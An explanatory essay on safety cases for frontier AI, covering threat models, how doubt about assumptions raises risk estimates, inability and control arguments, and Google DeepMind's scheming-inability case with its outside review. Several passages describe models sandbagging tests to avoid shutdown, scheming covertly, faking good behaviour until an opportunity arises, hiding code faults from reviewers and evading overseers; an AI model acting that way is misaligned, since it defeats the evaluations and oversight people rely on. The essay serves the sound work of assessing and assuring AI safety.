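# AI safety cases and the threat models they assume

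## Safety cases and the threat models they assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition largely from the UK Ministry of Defence and applies it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Typically, a developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Someone independent reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. The burden of proof lies with the developer, since reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. The developer therefore has to explain why its test results are enough, as well as report them.

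Safety cases are older than modern AI. The UK formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies had traditionally proved safety by following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow every rule without working out how its own plant might fail. Defence and aviation also adopted safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys.

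AI developers' and governments' interest in AI safety cases dates mostly from 2024. That year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up a research programme to write "sketches", partial safety cases for models more advanced than any then in existence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level", above which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) said that general release would follow only if a corporate governance body approved the case. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess catastrophic risk from its own models, often follow much the same form of argument. OpenAI treats the full safety case as a goal it has yet to reach. In its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and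 concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. In the older industries, engineers start the case when they start the design, identify hazards first, and maintain the document until the system retires. AI safety cases are mostly written after training, to justify releasing the model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which people trust because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with the test programme as only one part of the argument. Buhl and colleagues also want a document that begins during design, so the two groups differ less in principle than the AI safety cases written so far suggest. The timing matters for threat models in particular, because a developer that first lists the dangers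 when the model is finished can no longer easily change the model in response, and may be tempted to list the dangers it already knows how to argue away.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they sketch one for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is what the developer has to show. In the sketch, it is that the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more stays below one in ten million per year. The top-level claim is that the system meets this objective. The developer then breaks that claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, in this case that the model stays below a series of danger thresholds. The evidence for the sub-claims includes evaluation results, expert consultation and a report from outside "red-teamers", who try to make the system fail.

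The scope states the conditions under which all this holds: which version of the system, who has access, and for how long. Buhl and colleagues also put the assumptions here. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and "scaffolding", the software built around a model to get more out of it. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

Nobody can directly observe a risk of one in ten million per year. Testers can find that a model failed a certain task on a certain day. To support the top-level claim from that result, a safety case needs premises about what the task represents, what else could go wrong, and who might try to make it go wrong. Some of these premises appear in the scope statement, but others appear only within the detailed argument, so a reader who checks only the scope statement will miss them.

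### A worked example

A common way to make such premises visible is to draw the argument. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide from the firm that developed the notation, a claim is a statement that a reviewer can judge true or false. An argument describes the approach that connects a claim to its support, for instance "argue by considering safety of subsystems". An evidence item is a reference to a document, such as a test report. (Buhl and colleagues follow a rival notation, Goal Structuring Notation, and use "argument" for the whole hierarchy of claims.)

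Take an invented company that wants its engineers to use a coding model on internal software. The model proposes changes, an engineer reads each one, and approved changes go live. Written as an outline, with each item supporting the one it sits under, a small CAE diagram might run:

- Claim 1: for the next twelve months, the coding model is safe enough for the company's engineers to use on internal software.
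  - Argument 1: take the hazards one at a time.
    - Claim 2: the company has identified every relevant hazard.
      - Evidence: the record of a two-day hazard workshop.
    - Claim 3: no faulty change from the model will take the payment system down for more than a day.
      - Argument 3: the danger is a model that hides a fault on purpose. An engineer reads every change, so show that the model cannot get a serious fault past a reader.
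        - Claim 4: the model cannot write a serious fault that an experienced engineer would miss.
          - Evidence: 200 trials in which the model tried and engineers caught every fault.
    - Claim 5: the model cannot send customer records out of the company.
      - Evidence: an audit of the network settings.

Claim 5 has evidence under it but no argument. Adelard permits this where the approach is straightforward or the audience knows it well. Feakins and colleagues object to a published AI case that also gave only evidence for its claim that a model posed no risk of novel cyberattacks. Their objection holds in this example, at least, because the step from the audit to Claim 5 depends on records leaving only through the network connections the auditors checked. An engineer could break that assumption by pasting the model's output, including customer details, into an email to a supplier.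 If the company had written out the argument, a reviewer could have questioned the assumption.

Four things in this diagram are easy to run together:

| | What it settles | In the example | Where it enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Which harms count | Payment outages of over a day and leaks of customer records; not slow code, or engineers losing their skills | Claim 1, in the meaning of "safe enough" |
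| Hazard list | Which conditions or events can lead to those harms | A faulty change goes live; the model can read customer records | Argument 1, with Claim 2 as the premise that the list is complete |
| Threat model | Who or what could cause the harm, by which routes, with what abilities | A model that hides a fault on purpose, in code that an engineer will read | Argument 3, and unstated between Claim 5 and its evidence |
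| Capability assumption | What the model, or a person using it, can or cannot do | The model cannot fool an experienced reader | Claim 4 |

Scope here means only the choice of harms, a narrower meaning than in Buhl and colleagues' scheme. Claim 2 is a completeness claim, a premise that the authors have considered all the relevant hazards, routes or actors.

Suppose the payment system goes down for two days. If the model hid a fault and the reader missed it, Claim 4 was false, and more or better trials might have shown this beforehand. If instead the model made an honest mistake and a tired engineer approved the change without reading it, Claim 4 may well be true. The 200 trials were sound, and the model still cannot fool an attentive reader. But the threat model did not cover inattentive readers, and another 2,000 trials of the same kind would not have revealed the gap. If the model deleted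 files that the payment system needed while clearing out old ones, Claim 2 was false, because the company had considered only code changes and never listed this hazard. Every claim in the diagram can be true even if the engineers slowly forget how to maintain the system themselves, a harm that the company chose not to count.

The invented company has an easy job because it only has to consider one tool, known users and two harms. But developers release general-purpose models for open-ended use, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a model individually. The developer therefore has to choose which scenarios to assess, and the safety case depends on that choice.

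### How published work uses the terms

AI researchers and safety engineers do not share a vocabulary for these concepts. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses "threat models" for the concrete outcomes that a developer must rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's server. In the table's terms, these outcomes are closer to entries on the hazard list. Feakins and colleagues, writing from the engineering side, similarly suggest that AI researchers use "threat model" to mean roughly what the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls a "hazardous event", an event that can cause harm. This loose usage can lead a developer with a list of outcomes to believe that it has a threat model when nobody has written down who would cause those outcomes, or how.

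Google's framework separates scope, risk domains, paths to harm and capability thresholds more clearly than most frameworks do, and shows how they depend on one another. Google limits the framework to severe risks from high-impact capabilities, and names the domains where it expects them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and automated AI research together with misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend. Google then looks for "the main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm, and sets each critical capability level at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them.

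So the thresholds can be no better than the list of paths. A model that reaches no threshold counts as an acceptable risk, on the reasoning that it should lack the abilities the harmful scenarios require. If Google missed a path that takes less ability than the ones it foresaw, a model could stay under every threshold and still be able to follow that path. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of thresholds for some of the domains, to catch significant risks that appear earlier, and it says that it keeps looking for further domains. Both steps make an oversight less likely, but neither is evidence that the present list is complete.

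Even the scope of a safety case can be unclear to outside reviewers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They could not tell whether harm from plain mistakes counted, or whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

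### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can make into four types, and expect developers to move from the first type towards the last as models become more capable.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if it or its user tried. This type of argument depends most heavily on assumptions about capability. Testers cannot let a model attempt the real harm, so they set proxy tasks and assume that a model that fails them could not cause the real harm. They must also assume that they are about as good as the model and its users at thinking of ways to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues single out this second assumption as difficult to justify, since a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy and will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task.

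In a control argument, the model might be capable of the harm, but safeguards such as monitoring or restricted access prevent it. Claim 3 in the coding example is a control argument, and its safeguard is the engineer who reads each change. The main assumption is that the safeguards hold against the best strategy available to the model or its user. Testers check this by listing strategies and trying them, so a gap in the threat model weakens a control argument as much as it weakens an inability argument.

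A trustworthiness argument is that a model capable of causing the harm will not do so, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. This depends on whether good behaviour in tests carries over to use, and Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why it might not. Real users may put far more effort into making the model misbehave than the evaluators did. Some inputs are too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in deployment. A model might also fake good behaviour while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. This type of argument depends less on a full list of routes to harm, since a model that behaves as intended won't deliberately take any of them. It gives little assurance if someone steals the model and retrains it.

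The last argument is deference, in which AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe. The developer must assume that the advisers are competent and honest, so it must first make a trustworthiness argument about them.

In 2024 AISI judged that arguments based on capability tests were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models then lacked the necessary abilities. Buhl and colleagues expected these arguments to stop being enough as models improved, and warned that researchers knew much less about how to support the other three types of argument with evidence.

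All four types require the developer to choose a threat model. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer picks the outcomes to rule out and defends its claims about the setting before it argues anything about the model's behaviour. One of their examples is the claim that companies with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service, and testing the model provides no evidence about whether they will.

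A premise of this kind can be a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the conclusion would lose most of its support if the premise were false, or it can matter little. In the example, the tired engineer doesn't affect Claim 5, so the company has as much reason as before to think its customer records are safe. But it has lost most of its reason to trust the payment system, and Claim 1 depends on both. It is therefore useful to ask how much support the conclusion would still have if the threat model were wrong.

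## How much a doubtful assumption weakens a conclusion

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that it would be naive to adopt this figure, because it is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The chance that the argument is flawed is probably much larger than one in a billion, since among a billion arguments that looked watertight, we would expect many to have hidden flaws.

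The same reasoning applies to a safety case. Let A be its threat model, the assumption that harm could come only from the actors, by the routes and with the abilities that the authors considered. Then:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

P(harm | A) is the probability of harm if A is true. The formula is a standard law of probability and holds for any A. Ord and colleagues let A stand for the soundness of the whole argument, including its theory, its model of the situation and its arithmetic. Here A covers only the threat model, which is one part of the argument, so it leaves out some of the ways a safety case can be wrong.

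In Ord and colleagues' example, a report has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times what the report claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

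A mistake in an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that puts a candidate's chances at 999,999,999 in a billion. Someone without the model might say fifty-fifty. If the model may have a bug, there is less reason to move away from fifty-fifty, whichever direction the error is in. The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues point out that the same extra risk that doubles an estimate of 0.001% would raise an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%.

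### The particle collider

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the stars. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

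That analysis took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the analysis. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because observers will always find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. By then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

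Tegmark and Bostrom also corrected the argument, and their new bound, below one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original. The episode is therefore good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but not that the danger is usually real when they do. It was real in another of Ord and colleagues' examples, the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

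### A threat model with numbers

The company whose engineers check a coding model's changes before they go live can serve as an example, with invented numbers. If the threat model is right, the chance of a long payment outage in the coming year is 1 in 10,000. If it is wrong, perhaps because tired engineers approve changes without reading them, the chance is 1 in 100. The company is 95% sure that the threat model is right, so the first term of the formula is 0.95 in 10,000 and the second is 5 in 10,000, for a total of about 6 in 10,000.

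Each percentage point of doubt about the threat model adds roughly 1 in 10,000 to the risk. If the company's board will accept no more than 2 in 10,000, P(not A) must be about 1% or less. More testing of the same kind hardly helps. If further trials cut P(harm | A) tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, the total would still be about 5 in 10,000. Halving the doubt about the threat model instead would bring the total down to about 3.5 in 10,000.

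*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) reaches the same result for systems such as new aircraft. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a billion uses, and certain that even if they are wrong it fails no more than once in a thousand. They can then conclude only that the chance of failure on the next use is at most about 1 in 100,000, and almost all of that bound comes from the 1% chance that they are wrong.

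This makes the targets people have proposed for AI hard to meet. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the limit for a mass-casualty event is one in ten million per year. If a wrong threat model meant, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an event each year, the developer would need to be at least 99.99% sure of its threat model, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would justify that. Otherwise, the developer would need separate reasons why the event would be unlikely even if the threat model were wrong. If those reasons brought the chance down to 1 in 100,000, the developer could meet the target with almost 1% doubt about its threat model.

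### Several assumptions, or the same one twice

A threat model usually contains several assumptions. If there are five, each 98% likely to be true and independent of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.98^5, or about 90%. With twenty, it is about 67%.

Independence matters little in the five-assumption case. The total doubt can't exceed the sum of the five doubts, which is 10%, however the assumptions are connected. If they are all true or all false together, it is only 2%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call adding the doubts the "sum of doubts" method. They no longer recommend it for general use, because it gives very low confidence in the top-level claim of any long argument, almost regardless of the argument's content. Where each sub-claim builds on the ones before it, they instead multiply the confidence in each, given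 that the earlier ones are true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that high numerical confidence would be very hard to reach for claims that must all hold.

Independence between safeguards matters a lot because a developer may multiply their failure rates to get a very small combined rate. Suppose the coding company adds an automated scanner. In tests on faults written by the company's own staff, the engineer and the scanner each miss 1%. If they miss faults independently, both will miss only 1 fault in 10,000.

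But both test results depend on the premise that real faults resemble the ones the staff wrote. If there is a 2% chance that this premise is false, and both safeguards would then fail together half the time, that alone gives a joint failure rate of 2% × 50%, or 1%, a hundred times the company's figure. Each safeguard by itself would fail about 2% of the time, so adding the second only halves the risk.

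Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They checked seven techniques for making AI models behave as intended against seven ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failure modes are shared. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4 also relies on a shared premise. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, the report uses the model's inability to reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks as an argument against every route to sabotage.

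Arguments, like safeguards, can share a premise. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, modelled a safety case with two "legs": a run of tests without a failure, and a formal proof that the software meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof is worth little and the testers are more likely to be checking for the wrong results. In one fairly plausible version of the model, adding the second leg cut the doubt by two thirds. In others, entirely favourable evidence from the second leg lowered overall confidence. This can happen when a wrong specification makes the favourable result more likely, because the result is then evidence that the specification, on which both legs depend, is wrong.

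Bloomfield and Rushby combine two legs of an argument, one that gives 95% confidence and another that gives 90%. If the legs are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply by their confidence that the legs are independent, say 90%, and get 89.5%. That seems too harsh, because it assumes zero confidence if the legs are related, even though the first leg gave 95% on its own. A fairer floor would be the confidence from the stronger leg, which Bloomfield and Rushby themselves use when one leg adds nothing to the other.

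### Doubtful premises and load-bearing ones

The formula can be rearranged to separate two properties of a premise:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) + P(not A) × [P(harm | not A) − P(harm | A)]

P(not A) is how doubtful the premise is. The part in square brackets is how far the conclusion moves if a reviewer drops the premise and treats it as false. Call this the fragility of the safety case with respect to that premise. A load-bearing premise is one for which fragility is high. Three invented premises for the coding company show why the two properties need separate attention, starting each time from a risk of 1 in 10,000:

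| Premise | Chance it is false | Risk if it is false | Added to the total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model proposes at most 50 changes a day | 30% | 2 in 10,000 | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| Engineers read every change | 5% | 100 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| The software blocks any change that no engineer approved | 0.1% | 5,000 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |

The limit of 50 changes hardly affects the conclusion, although it looks like the weakest premise. The premise about blocking unapproved changes looks solid, but it adds as much risk as the premise about engineers' reading, which is fifty times more likely to be false.

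Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* draws the same distinction for plans in general. If you plan a romantic dinner, the other person's availability is a load-bearing assumption. It is also vulnerable for a first date, but probably safe for your spouse's birthday. Dewar tells planners to concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. This is sensible for most everyday and business plans, but when the risk is catastrophic, so much can depend on a premise that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is false deserves attention.

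METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, doubted one premise of Anthropic's sabotage risk report but lowered its confidence in the conclusion only slightly. It thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning without the evaluations making this obvious. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on limited capability, and the same doubt about a more capable model would have weakened it more. Towards the start of its work, METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that it expected to be "load-bearing", meaning that the conclusion depended on them.

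### Can anyone supply the numbers?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows P(not A) or P(harm | not A). The first is largely the probability that whoever wrote the argument missed something, which they can't look up. The second is even harder to estimate, because "not A" covers cases with little in common, from a tired engineer to events that nobody can yet describe. Ord and colleagues concede that we have "very little idea" what the second number should be for a particle collider. On this view, the formula only restates ignorance in symbols, and an invented 5% may look like a measurement.

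*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people who manage risks routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and have no alternative when they must make a choice. This is true, but it doesn't make the judgements any better. The more useful replies offer ways to draw conclusions from the formula without knowing the numbers.

One approach is to work out what the probabilities would have to be. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so P(not A) × P(disaster | not A) has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one in 10,000 such safety arguments has a serious flaw, the chance of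 disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume that the chance is this low without a substantive argument.

A physicist may well be right that a hole in a safety argument is no reason to expect a disaster, and that 0.15% is a high probability for the end of the world, but this needs a further argument. The main safety paper on black holes had partly provided one. It argued that any black holes would decay. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed the Earth to the same danger. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars would limit how fast they could grow. Each argument applies if the previous one fails, which is much better than relying on one argument that gives a very small probability. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the paper, did give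 a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but a number that small can only describe the risk if the physics is right.

Another approach is sensitivity analysis, in which you vary the unknown numbers and see whether the decision changes. For the coding company, with P(harm | A) fixed at 1 in 10,000, the total risk per 10,000 would be:

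| Chance the threat model is wrong | Risk if wrong: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if wrong: 1 in 100 | Risk if wrong: 1 in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 6.0 | 51 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 21 | 201 |

A board with a risk limit of 2 in 10,000 doesn't have to settle every disagreement about an assumption. If the chance of an outage would be only 1 in 1,000 when the assumption is false, it doesn't matter whether the doubt is 1% or 5%. If the chance would be 1 in 10, even 1% doubt is far too much. Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.

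The third approach, conservative Bayesian inference, comes from research on software dependability. An assessor states only the few beliefs they are willing to defend. Many probability distributions will fit those beliefs, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out the simplest case. They had in mind the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK, where experts could not agree that the protection software would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be enough, and some people reasoned that they could treat this weaker claim as certain because it was so cautious. To test this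 reasoning, let x be the assessor's doubt that the failure probability is at most y. In the worst case, the system always fails if that doubt is correct, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as x + y − xy. To claim a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 on this basis, an assessor would need 99.91% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000.

That is too strict to be much use before a system starts running, but the bound falls quickly once it does, because a system that always fails would fail at once. An assessor who is 99% confident in 5 in 10,000 can at first claim only about 105 in 10,000. After 50 demands without a failure, the figure is below 6. It will never fall below 5, however long the system runs without failing, unless the assessor states a further belief, such as that the software may have no faults at all. An assessor who starts out less confident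 has to wait longer. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate that someone 80% confident in 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free uses to believe even 1 in 10,000.

A backup claim can reduce the initial risk when the main claim is doubtful. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, while the other 10% have one every hundred flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. If engineers could show separately that even the bad models have an accident no more than once in 10,000 flights, the risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. Regulators like to see this kind of extra material, which would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

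These methods partly answer the objection. An assessor no longer has to supply P(harm | not A), since they can assume the worst and let experience improve on it, but they still have to say how confident they are in the main claim. The 2011 result also assumes that past use is representative of future use, that someone notices every failure, and that demands are independent. On independence, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures could, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

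For AI models, the assumption of representative use is the hardest of these to defend. Fifty days without an incident are some evidence about the risk from tired engineers and honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who has not yet appeared or a model that behaves well while it waits for a better opportunity. Developers also replace their models often, and must rebuild at least part of the record for each new one.

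## Claims that a model is not capable enough to cause severe harm

A new model has no operating record, so a developer needs some other reason to think it is safe to use or release. For most of the short history of AI safety cases, that reason has been an inability argument. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out a detailed inability argument about the risk that a model would help people carry out cyberattacks. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood type of argument, and because developers were already relying on it, often without saying so.

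### From a cyberattack to a test score

The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not quantify "unacceptable" because they think nobody can reliably derive a probability of harm from test results, and that a number would suggest rigour that does not exist. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones.

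Testers can list conventional attacks and check whether a model could help with them, but they can't do this for attacks that nobody has described. For these novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. This part of the inability case therefore depends on the developer reacting in time. Goemans and colleagues note that it could fail because the harm could arrive faster than the response, or because developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw them.

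For conventional attacks, the developer draws up "risk models", each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model can't raise this person's skill to the next level, that of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer must check at least the risk models that demand the least ability, on the reasoning that an AI model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

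This assumption about actors is questionable because it treats difficulty as one scale for everyone. A model might be useless to a beginner, who can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, and still save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the template covers attackers' skill but not the volume of attacks. A model that makes nobody more skilled could still let existing attackers strike more often. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know which risk model is the easiest.

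Next, the developer needs a way to test the ability. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a practice system. One set of exercises covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. This assumes that performance on the exercises tracks performance in the real world, and that the pass mark separates a harmless model from one that is useful to attackers. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. They can measure this in experiments, but volunteers don't have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

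A developer can conclude from a failed test that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if a model with that ability would have passed. The argument still holds if some harmless models pass too, though this leads to unnecessary caution. A proxy task should therefore be easier than the harm it stands for, because a test that is too hard, or that requires an irrelevant skill, can make a dangerous model look safe. But Goemans and colleagues point out that developers under commercial pressure have an incentive to choose tasks that their model fails.

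Testing also involves assumptions about tools and effort. Someone with technical skill could build an agent around the model that does more than the model can do in a chat window, so testers have to build such agents too. Modest effort may be enough if the assumed attacker is a beginner, but for a sophisticated attacker, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and training examples until the results stop getting better. Even then, a state might have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, which the testers can't match. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting cautious pass marks to allow for this.

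Testers also have to assume that the model is trying to do well. "Sandbagging" means that a model deliberately does badly on a test, for instance to avoid being shut down. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called this hypothetical and thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Their main protection was to train the model further on examples of success, which should bring out any ability it was holding back, though they listed ways this could fail. They then assumed, without offering evidence, that sandbagging and a lack of effort by testers were the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability.

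This argument was reasonable for the models of 2024. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as "very capable at software engineering and cybersecurity tasks". Such a model would be unlikely to fail exercises designed for apprentices, so the claim at the bottom of the template would probably be false for it, and the claims above would lose their support. Anthropic released the model only to a small group of customers but used it heavily itself. It said that limits on the model's access were not enough to rule out any of the six pathways to harm it considered. Anthropic based its conclusion that the risk was "very low" on evidence that the model was unlikely to attempt serious harm and that monitoring and security would probably stop it if it did.

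That update covers harm that a model causes on its own, whereas the cyber template covers misuse, on which there is less evidence. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report left cyberattacks out of its core threat models, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Even if that argument is right, it concerns the severity of the harm and doesn't support the claim that the model lacks the ability to cause it. The template may still work for weaker models, but the inability argument about cyberattacks probably no longer holds for the strongest ones.

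### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues, more explicitly than most safety cases, that the model is not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) when the company uses it internally.

Barrett and colleagues describe the argument as having two parts. The first is a theory that a misaligned model would need both "top human-level stealth" and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth at that level means avoiding its overseers' notice as well as the most skilled people could. Basic situational awareness means knowing facts about itself and its deployment, using them to get things done, and seeking out more. The second part is the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

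Confidence that a model can't cause severe harm depends heavily on which abilities the harm is assumed to require, as some invented numbers show. Suppose testers are 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If harm requires both, they can be 99% sure that the model can't cause it. If either ability alone is enough, the developer has to show that the model lacks both, and confidence falls to 81% with the same test results. Barrett and colleagues argue that either ability could be enough, for example because the people who deploy a model may give it information that it would otherwise need situational awareness to obtain.

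Google based the stealth requirement on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. As the reviewers noticed, the argument therefore isn't purely about inability, because how much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. If they become careless, a model that was not stealthy enough to cause harm last month may be stealthy enough this month, even if the model hasn't changed.

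Google ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the two stealth tests that most directly required covert action. Two other stealth tests gave weak evidence of ability. In one of these, current models swayed a person's decision unnoticed 35% to 56% of the time. In the situational awareness tests, models did not reliably discover and use the facts they needed about their surroundings. Google concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

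Barrett and colleagues list twenty doubts about Google's argument that its model is not capable enough to cause severe harm, ten of which Google had already raised. Several concern the comparison with employees. A model might have some other superhuman ability that people can't follow, act too fast for them, or have more opportunities to cause harm. Companies might also watch models less closely than staff, because there is too much AI-written code to check or because oversight costs money. Other doubts concern the tests, which may be too hard or too specific. Google had few human results to compare the model with, and advised readers to take them "with a pinch of salt". It also accepted that a failed test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because the software around the model will improve and the model might sandbag or recognise the test. Google still expected the case to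 hold for the model's immediate successors within four months.

### The outside review

The six members of Barrett's team each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield, who also co-wrote the review, developed with Rushby. Under this method, a safety case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Google clarified the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but had little other contact with the team.

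The reviewers couldn't establish whether Google had used the case to decide about deployment or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for deployment, which explains some of the faults they found, such as the lack of a formal hazard log. Nobody would expect a research paper to include one.

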